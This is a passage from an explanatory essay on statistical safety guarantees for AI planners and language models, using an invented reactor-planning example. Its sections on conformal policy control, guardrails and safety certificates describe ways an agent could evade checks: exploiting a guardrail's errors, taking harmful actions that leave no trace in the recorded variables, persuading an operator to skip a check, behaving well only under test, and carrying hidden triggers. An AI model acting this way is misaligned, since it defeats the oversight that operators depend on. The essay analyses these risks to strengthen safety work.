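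Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions, using other researchers' measurements of all 8,192 combinations. They trained on 96 to 384 sequences, then drew a new sequence with a probability that rose exponentially with its predicted brightness. With a 90% target, coverage for blue fluorescence reached at most 92.4%, so the sets were hardly larger than necessary. But when the design procedure strongly favoured high predictions and had 192 or fewer training sequences, many of the sets contained the entire range of brightness. In a second test, on the shell proteins of a virus used in gene therapy, the procedure that most strongly favoured high predictions produced infinite sets for more than 17% of its designs. These sets at least show the designer that the model has too little information about the recommended sequences.

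### Weights for any order of events

When a planner retrains after every run, each choice depends on all the earlier choices and results. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proves that conformal prediction can still give valid guarantees in this case, and for any other joint data distribution that has a probability density.

The proof again imagines that we have all the records but have forgotten their order. By the definition of conditional probability,

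P(record i is the newest) = (total density of the orderings with i last) / (total density of all orderings)

These are the permutation weights. The wrapper uses them to find the cutoff, as in ordinary weighted conformal prediction, and coverage is again at least 1 − α.

Suppose an AI chooses its first feed rate by tossing a coin. After a low-feed run, it chooses a high feed rate with probability 90%, and after a high-feed run that stayed cool, with probability 60%. The plant has records of one low-feed run and one high-feed run that stayed cool. Without using their order, we can calculate which run is probably newer. The AI's choices give "high, low" a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and "low, high" a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the high-feed run is the newer one with probability 0.45/0.65, or 69%. The reactor's behaviour doesn't affect this result, because the probabilities of the two peaks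 would multiply both weights equally and cancel.

This cancellation makes the theorem useful for planners. Applying the theorem generally requires knowing the joint density of all the data, which is the kind of knowledge conformal prediction is meant to do without. But if the reactor's response to each setting stays fixed, only the probabilities of the choices are needed, and an AI that chooses at random with known probabilities can supply them.

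The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle. Ten calibration runs and one new run can be ordered in about 40 million ways. Even if the first 1,000 runs are independent and only the last five come from the planner, the exact calculation has about 10¹⁵ terms. Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the factors from the last few steps. Keeping two steps reduces the calculation for the plant to about a million terms, but the weights become estimates and the exact guarantee no longer applies.

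In simulated protein design starting from 32 sequences, these estimates kept coverage above the target in all five rounds, while ordinary conformal prediction and the one-step weights of Fannjiang and colleagues fell below it. In a test of active learning, where a model picks the cases it is least sure about, the estimated weights maintained coverage for 70 steps, while adaptive conformal inference and other methods lost it. With a neural network, some intervals were infinite. Prinster and colleagues kept the intervals finite by limiting how strongly the agent favoured particular choices.

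### Why valid sets don't license choosing a policy

These methods give a valid set for a policy fixed in advance. *Conformal Policy Control* explains that the coverage guarantee no longer holds if someone calculates the sets or the risk for many policies and then deploys the most productive one that looks safe. The deployed policy then depends on the calibration data in a way that the weights ignore. Fannjiang, who co-wrote that paper, and colleagues had recommended something close to this, comparing set sizes to decide how greedy a design procedure should be.

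Suppose the plant has 1,000 runs from a test vessel built to survive overheating. The policy that produced these runs chose a high feed rate in 50 of them, or 5%. The engineers don't know that 4% of high-feed runs overheat and other runs never do, so 0.2% of all runs overheat under this policy. The plant accepts up to 1%. An AI has learned a more productive policy that chooses a high feed rate 90% of the time, and the engineers may choose any high-feed share between 5% and 90%.

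If k of the 50 high-feed runs overheated, reweighting gives an estimated harm rate of k/50 times the high-feed share. For each fixed share, this estimate is right on average. The engineers choose the largest share for which it is at most 1%:

| Overheated runs among the 50 | Chance | Naive choice: high-feed share and true harm | Conformal policy control: high-feed share and true harm |
|---|---|---|---|
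| 0 | 13% | 90%, 3.6% | 51%, 2.0% |
| 1 | 27% | 50%, 2.0% | 25%, 1.0% |
| 2 | 28% | 25%, 1.0% | 17%, 0.7% |
| 3 | 18% | 17%, 0.7% | 13%, 0.5% |
| 4 or more | 14% | at most 13%, 0.5% | at most 10%, 0.4% |
| Average harm | | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The naive choice exceeds the limit on average, because the engineers choose an aggressive policy when the calibration set happens to contain few accidents, which is also when their estimate is too low. They could check the chosen policy on fresh runs, but if it failed, they would need another fresh set to check the next policy.

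### Conformal policy control

The last column of the table comes from the method of Prinster and colleagues (2026), which makes the choice of policy part of the calibration:

1. Start with a safe policy π₀ whose expected loss is at most α, and record its actions and losses.
2. Train an optimised policy π by any method.
3. For each cap β, define a constrained policy that chooses actions with probability proportional to min(π, β × π₀).
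4. Start at the smallest β and raise it while Σ w̃ᵢ × lossᵢ + w̃_max × B ≤ α. Stop at the first failure and keep the last value that passed.

The cap limits how much more the constrained policy can favour an action than the safe policy does. Increasing β from very small to very large moves the constrained policy from the safe policy to the optimised one. In step 4, w̃ᵢ is recorded run i's share of the total weight, calculated from the permutation weights. B is the largest possible loss, and w̃_max is the largest share that any new action could have. The formula therefore uses the worst case for the new action, in which both its weight and its loss are as large as possible.

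In the reactor, the optimised policy is 18 times as likely as the safe one to choose a high feed rate. For a cap β between about 0.11 and 18, the constrained policy chooses a high feed rate with probability β/(β + 2). If none of the 50 high-feed runs overheated, the search stops at β = 2.0, and this probability is 51%. If one run overheated, the search stops at β = 0.67, and the probability is 25%.

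To act, the AI draws an action from the optimised policy and accepts it with probability β × π₀/π, or always if that value exceeds 1. If it rejects the action, it draws another. At β = 2, it accepts every low-feed proposal and one in nine high-feed proposals, so about half of the runs it carries out have a high feed rate. The plant can change α later without retraining either policy.

### The theorem and its stability term

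Ordinary conformal risk control doesn't cover this search, because it needs a dial that never increases the loss when turned towards caution. The cap changes which actions the AI takes, not how harmful each action is, and the expected loss can rise and fall as β grows. Prinster and colleagues therefore first extend risk control to losses that move in both directions. Their generalized version picks the least cautious setting at which the corrected average loss is within α, both there and at every more cautious setting. For exchangeable cases,

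expected loss ≤ α + K × ε

where K limits how fast a loss can change with the setting, and ε is the average change in the chosen setting when one calibration case replaces another. Some such term is necessary. The paper constructs three bounded loss curves for which the procedure always chooses a setting where the unseen case has its largest loss, 1.5 times α. (Another 2026 method for such losses, mentioned earlier, also relies on stability but measures it by leaving a case out.)

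The corresponding theorem for policies is

expected loss in round t ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

Here ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration case replaces another. K no longer appears because the cap itself guarantees smoothness. Raising β by 1% changes the probability of any action by at most about 1%. The engineers therefore don't have to assume anything about how smoothly harm varies in the world, which would be hard to check.

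The stability term matters most for strict targets. With B = 1, an ε of 1% raises the bound to 20.8% when α = 20%, which is harmless, but to 1.01% when α = 0.01%, about a hundred times the target. The choice of β can also be quite unstable when accidents are rare. In the reactor, a single overheated run cuts β to a third. For the generalized risk control method, engineers who know K can calculate how far one case could move the setting and lower α to compensate. Prinster and colleagues state that an analogous result would hold for policies.

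The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. If a plant's 50 high-feed runs all stayed cool, its operators would deploy a policy with a 2% harm rate and have no way of knowing it. The bound applies to each round separately, so 100 rounds with a 1% bound on each could lead to one accident on average.

### What the implementation approximates

The theorem uses exact permutation weights, which require too much computation in practice. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all recorded actions as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies. An action's weight is its probability under the constrained policy divided by its probability under the mixture. These weights are exact for the reactor example, where all the data came from one policy, but not after several rounds of learning.

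They also estimate w̃_max from a sample of proposed actions. The true value is the largest ratio over all possible actions, and a sample can easily miss a rare action with a much higher ratio. This is worrying for safety because a search might find the kind of action that the safe policy almost never took. If a plant has a short list of permitted settings, its operators could calculate the maximum exactly.

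### The weight kept for the unseen case

Even if none of the recorded runs did any harm, the rule in step 4 still requires w̃_max × B ≤ α. This puts a floor under the risk level that the plant can certify. For the safe policy, all weights are equal and the floor is B/(n + 1), or about 0.1% with 1,000 runs and B = 1. If the constrained policy is up to r times as likely as the safe one to take some action, the recorded weights add up to about n and the floor becomes

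α ≥ r/(n + r)

The AI's full policy has r = 18, so 1,000 harmless runs support a limit of 1.8% at best. A limit of 1% would require 1,782 harmless runs, and 0.01% would require about 180,000. If α is below the floor for every β, the method falls back on the safe policy. The claim that this policy is safe then depends entirely on the assumption in step 1.

### Results at generous risk levels

Prinster and colleagues tested generalized risk control on medical answers written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. After another model split each answer into separate claims, the method removed those whose confidence score fell below a threshold. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false, which a stricter threshold can increase by removing true claims. The method kept the average loss at or below every target tested. It also retained at least as many true claims as Learn then Test and a version of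 risk control that forces each loss to be monotonic, and often many more.

The first tests of policy control itself used active learning on three data sets: robot-arm movements, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. Some records were marked off limits, and the model could select them at most 20% of the time. The method kept to this limit while the model's prediction error fell, in some cases to a lower level than without any control.

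The hardest test was a simulated version of biological sequence design. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, learned from their scores and tried again. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible, meaning they broke the rules for a valid sequence. The infeasible share followed the chosen α when control was applied. Moderate limits, with α above 60%, gave slightly better sequences than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

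An infeasible sequence results in only one failed trial, so a limit of 60% makes sense there, but it would be far too high for a reactor. The experiments show that the method can restrain a policy that is drifting towards bad actions, but they don't test it at the risk levels where the stability term and the floor become serious problems.

### When other people react

Conformal policy control assumes that the same action in the same situation always carries the same risk. This can fail when people change their behavior in response to the system. If an AI starts proposing higher feed rates, the operators may open the coolant valve earlier, and runs recorded before the change would then no longer show how the operators behave.

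*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for a car near a pedestrian. The car keeps a safety radius around the pedestrian's predicted path. A new plan changes how the pedestrian walks, which changes the radius the car needs, which changes the plan again.

They begin with a radius large enough to be safe, say 2 metres. The car then follows one fixed plan many times, and conformal calibration finds the radius q that contains the pedestrian's whole path with the required probability. Before the car switches to a new plan, the method adds an allowance for the pedestrian's reaction:

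new radius = q + S × (largest change in the car's controls)

The constant S limits how far a change of plan can move the pedestrian. If the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, faced both plans and the path stayed within q under the old one, it would stay within q plus S times the change under the new one. With invented values of q = 1.2 metres, S = 0.5 metres per m/s² and a change in acceleration of 0.4 m/s², the new radius is 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.4 metres. The car can now drive less cautiously than at the start, and it repeats the process with new data. The planner has to keep each change small because a bigger change needs a bigger radius.

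Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues aim for safety in every episode, whereas an earlier iterative method guaranteed it only once the plans had stopped changing. They also give conditions under which the plans stop changing, and they tested the approach on a car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter. Their calibration uses Hoeffding's inequality, which would require about 15,000 runs per episode for α = 1% and δ = 5%, compared with 299 for the exact binomial method.

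The requirement on S is harder to meet. Someone must know in advance how strongly people can react to the plan, and their reaction must change gradually as the plan changes. S can also grow quickly with the length of the plan, since each reaction affects the next. A pedestrian who turns back when the car passes a certain speed violates the assumption of gradual change, because a tiny change in the car's planned speed can then produce a large change in the pedestrian's path.

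### An agent that learns the estimator's errors

In the example with 100 harmful settings, the search found the guardrail's errors by chance. An agent trained against a guardrail can exploit them much more reliably, because a fixed network makes the same error every time. Once the agent finds a harmful setting that passes and has a high yield, training will reinforce that choice. A guardrail that misses 1% of harmful proposals in the calibration data could therefore miss nearly all of the trained agent's harmful proposals.

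A cap on the likelihood ratio limits this damage even if the agent knows every error. If the agent is at most r times as likely as the safe policy to take any action, its harm rate is at most r times that of the safe policy. Suppose the agent draws 100 settings from the safe policy and chooses one to run. No setting is more than 100 times as likely to be run as under the safe policy, so if the safe policy causes harm in 0.001% of runs, the agent causes harm in at most 0.1%, however it chooses.

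This protection depends on knowing the probabilities of the actions the system actually takes. Suppose harm depends on the order in which the valves open, but the plant records only feed rates. An agent could leave the feed rates unchanged and always open the valves in the dangerous order, and the calculated ratio would stay at 1. Ratios also multiply over a sequence of actions. If the agent can make each minute's action 1.1 times as probable, the ratio can reach about 117 over a 50-minute run.

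The environment must also stay the same. The theorem for policy control assumes a fixed mix of situations, and Prinster and colleagues advise recalibrating if it shifts. A capable agent may cause such shifts, for instance by leaving the reactor in an unusual state or by persuading an operator to skip a check. The iterative method allows for reactions, but one persuasive message can change an operator's behaviour completely. A value of S large enough to cover that change would rule out almost every plan.

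Finally, the cap multiplies the safe policy's harm rate, so the plant first needs a good bound on that rate. A thousand harmless runs show only that the rate is below 0.3%, with δ = 5%. At a ratio of 18, the bound on the agent's harm rate is then 5.4%.

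## Bounding harms too rare to appear in the data

The 0.3% bound from a thousand harmless runs comes from a short calculation. If each run independently causes harm with probability p, all n runs end safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound for a record without failures, and no other analysis of the same record can give a lower 95% bound without further assumptions. The average conformal guarantee has a similar limit, because its prediction sets are infinite when α is below 1/(n + 1). For a plant that carries out ten runs a day, the two limits are:

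| Target | Fewest runs, average conformal guarantee | Fewest harmless runs, 95% confidence | Time to collect the harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 1 month |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 | 8 years |
| One in a million | 999,999 | about 3 million | 820 years |
| One in a billion | about 1 billion | about 3 billion | 820,000 years |

A single failure along the way raises the 3 to about 4.7, so the third row would then need 4.7 million runs.

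A clean record is easy to overrate. Dalrymple and colleagues infer a failure rate below one per million miles from the million failure-free miles driven by the self-driving car in the opening section. But a car averaging one failure per million miles would have a 37% chance of producing the same record, so the confidence in their limit is only 63%. At 95% confidence, the record supports a limit of three failures per million miles.

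A Bayesian calculation gives no stronger assurance. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After seeing a period t₀ without failure, the observer assigns probability t₀/(t₀ + t) to a further period t without failure. A car that has driven a million miles without a failure therefore has only an even chance of driving the next million without one.

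A confident prior would help, but the conclusion would then rest almost entirely on that prior. If an observer wants to conclude that there is an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only 1,000, then in the simplest version of the model the observer must already believe before the test that there is an even chance of 999,000 failure-free hours.

### Lessons from life-critical software

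Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Civil aircraft are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a system at this limit still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, calculates how long it would take to test for such a rate. A program that fails on one ten-hour mission in a billion runs for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing. Testing a single copy would take an average of 1.1 million years to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years.

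Engineers could instead fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, but the rarest faults can take too long to find. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as its first six bugs were removed. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Frequent faults show up first, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

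A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit on the damage it might do. Retraining a world model carries the same risk. A plant that updates its network every month can't add up the clean runs from all the versions unless it has some other reason to believe that each new version is at least as safe as the one before.

Redundancy helps less when guardrails fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately developed programs tend to do this, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two guardrails each miss one harmful proposal in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same proposal only once in a million. But if half of each guardrail's misses come from an unusual chemistry that defeats both, they will miss the same proposal about once in 2,000 cases, which is 500 times as often. To show that the overlap is smaller,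 the plant would have to observe the joint failures, and the counting limit applies to those too.

### Extrapolating the largest errors

A conformal cutoff depends only on the ranks of the calibration errors, so it can't exceed the largest one. Extreme value theory also uses the sizes of the largest errors. Hydrologists use it to estimate a thousand-year flood from a century of records, and Pasche and colleagues combine it with conformal prediction.

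They choose a high threshold u and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the scores above it. Under mild conditions, the tail of almost any common distribution approaches this form as the threshold rises. If p_u is the share of scores above u, then for a larger score y,

P(score > y) ≈ p_u × [1 + ξ × (y − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets how spread out the large scores are, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, a value near zero means a roughly exponential one, and a negative ξ means that the scores have a maximum. Solving for the score that only a share α of cases exceed gives the cutoff:

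cutoff = u + (σ/ξ) × [(p_u/α)^ξ − 1]

In the reactor's invented data, 50 of the 1,000 signed errors exceed 9.9 °C. With σ = 4 °C and ξ = 0.1, the formula gives a margin of 16.9 °C at α = 1%, almost the same as the 16.8 °C from ordinary calibration. At α = 0.01%, the ordinary margin is infinite, but the formula gives 44 °C, so the guardrail would release settings with a predicted peak of up to 136 °C.

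Fifty errors do not determine ξ very precisely. Its standard error here is about 0.16, so −0.1 and 0.3 would both be reasonable values. If we adjust σ to keep the margin at 1% the same, the margin at 0.01% is about 31 °C for ξ = −0.1 and 70 °C for ξ = 0.3. With a 70 °C margin, the plant could hardly run anything.

Pasche and colleagues therefore use the upper end of a confidence interval for the cutoff instead of the best estimate. They split α between the chance that the interval misses the true cutoff and the chance that a new score exceeds that cutoff. If α is 0.01%, each part can be 0.005%. If the interval contains the true cutoff as often as it should, the prediction set has the required coverage.

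The simulations used 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and values of α from 0.1% down to 0.001%. The best estimate alone often gave too little coverage. The most cautious interval, profile likelihood, reached the target coverage on average in every scenario when the underlying predictions were exact. With a neural network's predictions, it fell slightly short in one scenario, at α = 0.001%. It also had numerical problems when the extrapolation went furthest, in up to 85% of repetitions with 1,000 cases and the smallest α. The researchers recommend a bootstrap interval as a substitute.

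They also forecast the next day's flow of the river Aare in Bern, where floods have caused some of Switzerland's worst damage. They calibrated on ten years of daily records and tested on the following 38 years. At 99.99% confidence, ordinary conformal intervals were infinite, while the extreme version gave finite limits that met the target for every prediction model they tried.

This is encouraging, but it's a weak test of the highest level, 99.99%. A correct limit at that level would fail about 1.4 times in 38 years, and if the true failure rate were twice the target, there would still be a 23% chance of seeing at most one failure. The researchers also left out the years after 1999 because of a major shift in the data, but a flood warning system in use would have had to cover those years.

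The method gives up the finite-sample guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction. Pasche and colleagues note that nobody can bound quantiles beyond the data without further assumptions about the distribution. The method assumes that the process behind the moderately large errors also produces the very large ones. Suppose a side reaction occurs in one reactor run in 5,000 and raises the peak 60 °C above the prediction. There is an 82% chance that none of the 1,000 calibration runs includes it. If none does, the fitted tail gives a margin of 44 °C at α = 0.01%, although 0.02% of runs exceed the prediction by 60 °C.

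### Concentrating on the dangerous side

Two other conformal methods handle severe outcomes without assuming a shape for the tail, but the counting limit still applies to both. The tail-specific intervals of Cuonzo and Deliu can reduce the number of runs a plant needs. A two-sided interval that allows 0.5% of misses on each side needs at least 199 calibration runs, while an upper limit alone at 1% needs 99. An upper limit at one in a million would still need about a million runs. For data that are not exchangeable, the intervals' guarantees hold only in the long run.

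The other approach limits the average loss in the worst cases. Finance calls this measure conditional value at risk. If q is the share of worst cases and L is the loss, it equals the smallest value, over all numbers t, of

t + (average of max(L − t, 0)) / q

In *Conformal Risk Training*, Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) use the fact that every choice of t gives an upper bound. They fix t using separate data, replace each loss L with t + max(L − t, 0)/q, and apply conformal risk control to the new losses. This answers a question the original paper on conformal risk control left open. They also train the model and the risk control together, which improved average performance in tests on tumour images and battery storage operation.

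The division by q brings the counting limit back. As in ordinary risk control, the method has to assume that the unseen case has the largest possible loss B. Even if every calibration loss is zero, the best available bound is

B / (q × (n + 1))

With 1,000 harmless runs, the plant can show that the average loss in the worst 1% of runs is at most about 10% of B. For the worst 0.1%, the bound is almost B, so the runs add almost nothing to what was already known. If B is the loss from destroying the vessel, even 10% of it may be far too much. The method can't be used at all if nobody can set B, because it needs a limit on how bad the worst case can be.

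### Making rare outputs common

Engineers can sample a language model as many times as their budget allows, whereas a reactor run is expensive and happens once. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also calculate the probability it assigns to each response. This lets them estimate the probabilities of very rare events without waiting for those events to occur at their natural rate.

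Rare responses matter because models answer so many queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave one response to each, always choosing the most likely next word, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each.

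To estimate such probabilities more cheaply, they use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change:

P(harm) ≈ average of [harmful (1 or 0) × P_original(response) / P_unsafe(response)]

If a harmful response is 1,000 times as probable under the unsafe version, it counts as one thousandth of a case. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

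The check on these estimates was direct sampling with 10,000 responses, so estimates far below 1 in 10,000 are largely untested. For one offensive request, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. After an innocent rewording, it rose to 1.5 in 1,000, roughly 300 million times as high. A very small probability for one exact wording is therefore weak evidence of what users will encounter.

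Angell and colleagues address this by estimating the risk for many wordings and using the distribution of these risks to predict the worst one among n new requests:

P(worst risk > τ) = 1 − P(risk of one request ≤ τ)ⁿ

Their predictions were accurate on reworded requests that they had set aside. However, they divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so most of the test requests had close relatives in the data used for the prediction. New kinds of request would be a harder test. (Earlier forecasts by Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used the probability of a fixed harmful text as a stand-in, because sampling was too expensive.)

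Importance sampling is right on average only if the unsafe version can produce every harmful response that the original can. Sampling from a mixture of the two models formally ensures this, but it does not ensure efficiency. Suppose 250 of the 500 samples come from the original model, none of the 500 is harmful, and the unsafe version makes threats more common but not subtle sabotage. The guaranteed bound for sabotage then comes from the 250 original samples alone and is 1.2%. Estimates far below that depend on having steered the model towards the right kind of harm. They also depend on the judge that labels the responses, and Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned system could produce harm that the judge overlooks.

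Other methods do not need an unsafe version of the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many responses in parallel and pause at intervals to group the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to turn harmful. They copy texts in the more dangerous-looking groups and drop some from the crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. For example, if 2 of 100 equally weighted texts look dangerous, the algorithm can copy them into 20 texts that each carry a weight of 0.1% instead of 1%. The estimate is the total weight of the harmful responses at the end. It is correct on average however the texts are grouped, though poor grouping makes it noisy.

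When a behaviour has degrees of severity, engineers can estimate the probability of a rare, severe event in stages. They multiply the probability of a mild event by the probability of a worse one given the mild one, and continue until they reach the severe event. Six stages with a probability of 10% each give one in a million, and no single stage is hard to measure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to excessively long and repetitive answers, using ten open-weight models and, for long answers only, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. As few as 200 queries were enough for an estimate. The prompts came from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues state that their results are not rates for real use.

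Estimates of this kind can also be dangerously low. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in small models with one to four layers. Methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Their own method works in stages on the model's internal activations, but it is unbiased only for a distribution fitted to those activations. It was generally more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more. For a plant deciding whether to release a run, an underestimate would usually be much worse than an overestimate.

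### Catastrophes inside the world model

The reactor's network can also produce rare events on demand. If simulating a run takes a millisecond, three million runs take 50 minutes, and the same sampling methods can make dangerous runs more frequent. Butler and Finelli recognised that fast testing can help slow systems. If a controller receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, reaching their one-in-a-billion target would take only 1.3 years of testing. They added that someone still has to determine whether each answer was correct, which in a simulation means relying on the world model's predictions.

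Three million simulations without harm show that the probability of harm in the model is below one in a million. To get a bound for the real reactor, the engineers have to add the difference between the model and reality, as for any other shift. A thousand real runs cannot rule out that the model is badly wrong in 0.3% of cases, so the bound for the reactor stays at about 0.3% however many simulations the engineers add.

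The model's probabilities for rare events may also depend on an error distribution that nobody chose with rare events in mind. Suppose the network predicts a peak of 150 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C. If its training assumed normally distributed errors, the probability of exceeding 180 °C is about one in a billion. Under a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, which has heavier tails, the probability is about one in 1,900. A few hundred ordinary runs may not clearly show which distribution fits better.

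A simulator based on well-tested physics can justify claims about conditions that the data don't cover. If chemists have measured how much heat a side reaction releases, the plant's engineers can calculate what happens at feed rates they have never tried. The guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the measurements and on the simulator including every important reaction. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to include all future effects relevant to safety and, where feasible, to overstate rather than understate them. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a formal proof likewise applies to a description of a system and its environment, and doesn't remove doubt about whether that description is right.

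Simulated catastrophes can be useful even if the model's probabilities are wrong. They can reveal a dangerous combination of settings, which engineers then check in a test vessel. They can also supply harmful examples for training the guardrail, and the 99 or more needed to calibrate it to a 1% miss rate. This guarantee covers real accidents only if they resemble the simulated ones, but it doesn't depend on how often the simulated accidents occur.

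### When no score exists

So far, the rare harm has been an extreme value of something the plant already measures. A peak of 200 °C may be unprecedented, but the thermometer would record it and the network would have predicted some temperature for that run. Suppose instead a new catalyst makes the reactor release a poisonous gas at 150 °C. The temperature prediction is accurate, so the score is small. Extreme value theory can't extrapolate from the largest temperature errors to the gas release, because those errors provide no information about the gas.

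The zero-failure bound works better here because it doesn't require anyone to name the harm in advance. If 1,000 runs caused no harm of any kind, the total rate of harm from all causes is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. This includes poisonous gas, provided that somebody would have noticed it and that future runs resemble the earlier ones. The bound does not cover damage that takes years to appear, such as slow corrosion. It also does not cover harms that only new conditions make possible, so the record from before the change of catalyst no longer applies.

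With AI systems, tests may not even resemble use. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system might recognise features found only in tests and behave well whenever it sees them. A developer could also hide a trigger for bad behaviour that is cryptographically hard to find. We would expect such a system to pass three million tests without a failure, whether its failure rate in use is one in a billion or one in ten.

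Past success with other systems offers little help. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its projects. An observer with no prior opinion should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. This estimate assumes that the next project is like the previous ones, but software engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

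### What near misses can supply

Some accidents have stages that operators can observe separately. Suppose overheating requires the main coolant pump to stall and the backup to fail. In the invented logs, the main pump stalled in 10 of 1,000 runs, and the backup started in all of 300 separate tests. With δ = 2.5% for each part, the bounds are 1.8% for a stall and 1.2% for a backup failure. Their product is about 0.022%, or one run in 4,500, which is much tighter than the 0.3% bound from counting accidents alone.

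The calculation works because stalls are common enough to measure, as the stages were in the tests on language models. It also requires the 300 tests to resemble real emergencies. A backup pump that starts in every routine test may not start in an emergency if the fault that stopped the main pump also cut the power.

Near misses are most informative when harm grows smoothly out of ordinary behaviour. For example, a run that peaks at 178 °C is evidence about the chance of reaching 181 °C. Mechanical engineers rely on this continuity when they test a part under more stress than it will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software normally lacks it, because failures come from particular combinations of events rather than too much of an identifiable stress. A program may show no sign of trouble on inputs only slightly different from the one that makes it fail. The same could be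 true of a neural network that proposes reactor settings, especially if it learned to exploit a narrow error in the guardrail.

Near misses can also give a rough idea of how much remains unseen. I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, showed in 1953 that the chance of the next case being of a new kind is roughly the share of past cases whose kind has appeared exactly once. If four kinds of near miss each occurred once in 1,000 runs, the next run has about a 0.4% chance of producing a kind that is not yet in the logs. The plant can't use this estimate to predict what the new kind will be, or whether it will cause harm or only a near miss.

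The bound of one in 4,500 also covers only accidents that begin with a stalled pump. The full probability is

P(harm) = P(harm after a stall) + P(harm without a stall)

If the engineers can't show from the design that overheating can happen only after a stall, they have to bound the second term from the clean record. With about 1,000 runs, that bound is again 0.3%.

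## Putting together a safety certificate and checking it

Suppose the reactor's engineers fix the planning AI and the guardrail, then put 30,000 independent proposals through them. The plant carries out every run the guardrail releases, and none exceeds 180 °C. The engineers can now calculate a certificate for the next 1,000 proposals in three steps:

1. With 95% confidence, the clean record limits the rate of released harm to 3/30,000, or 0.0001 per proposal.
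2. Deployment will differ from the trials. If no kind of proposal becomes more than five times as probable, the bound rises to 0.0005.
3. The probability of at least one accident is at most the sum over all 1,000 proposals, which is 0.5.

At ten proposals a day, eight years of trials without a failure cannot rule out a 0.5 probability of an accident in the following hundred days. The 0.5 is an upper bound rather than a forecast, since a reactor that could never overheat would produce the same record and the same bound.

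The limit of five has to hold for all 1,000 proposals, including those the AI makes after earlier runs have changed the plant's state. Step 3 works even if accidents cluster, and the bound would fall only to 39% if the runs were independent. The 5% chance that the trials were misleading doesn't grow with the number of proposals, because all the proposals rely on the same bound.

For n clean trials, a likelihood ratio of at most r and T proposals, the three steps amount to

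total risk ≤ T × r × ln(1/δ) / n

To bring the total down to 0.001, the plant needs 1,000 × 5 × 3/0.001 = 15 million clean trials, which would take about 4,100 years. With the 30,000 it has, it can certify two proposals at that level. Even then, there is a 5% chance that the data were misleading, which is much larger than the 0.1% risk being certified. Cutting that chance to 0.1% as well would take about 35 million trials.

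### What each assumption is worth

Extra assumptions can shrink particular terms in the formula:

| Extra assumption or restriction | Term it changes | Clean trials for a total risk of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15 million |
| Runs are independent of one another | The sum over proposals, but barely | 15 million |
| The AI's proposals follow the same distribution as in the trials | r falls from 5 to 1 | 3 million |
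| The certificate expires after ten proposals | T falls from 1,000 to 10 | 150,000 |
| Chemistry rules out overheating for 990 of the 1,000 proposals | T falls from 1,000 to 10 | 150,000, all of the remaining kind |
| A separate emergency cooling system fails at most once in 1,000 emergencies | Risk per proposal falls by a factor of 1,000 | 18,400, plus 3,700 tests of the cooling system |

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving certificates an expiry date. They would deploy a system for a limited period, then shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This makes each certificate easier to obtain, but the risks still accumulate. If 100 certificates cover 1,000 proposals and each carries a risk of 0.001, the risks add up to 0.1.

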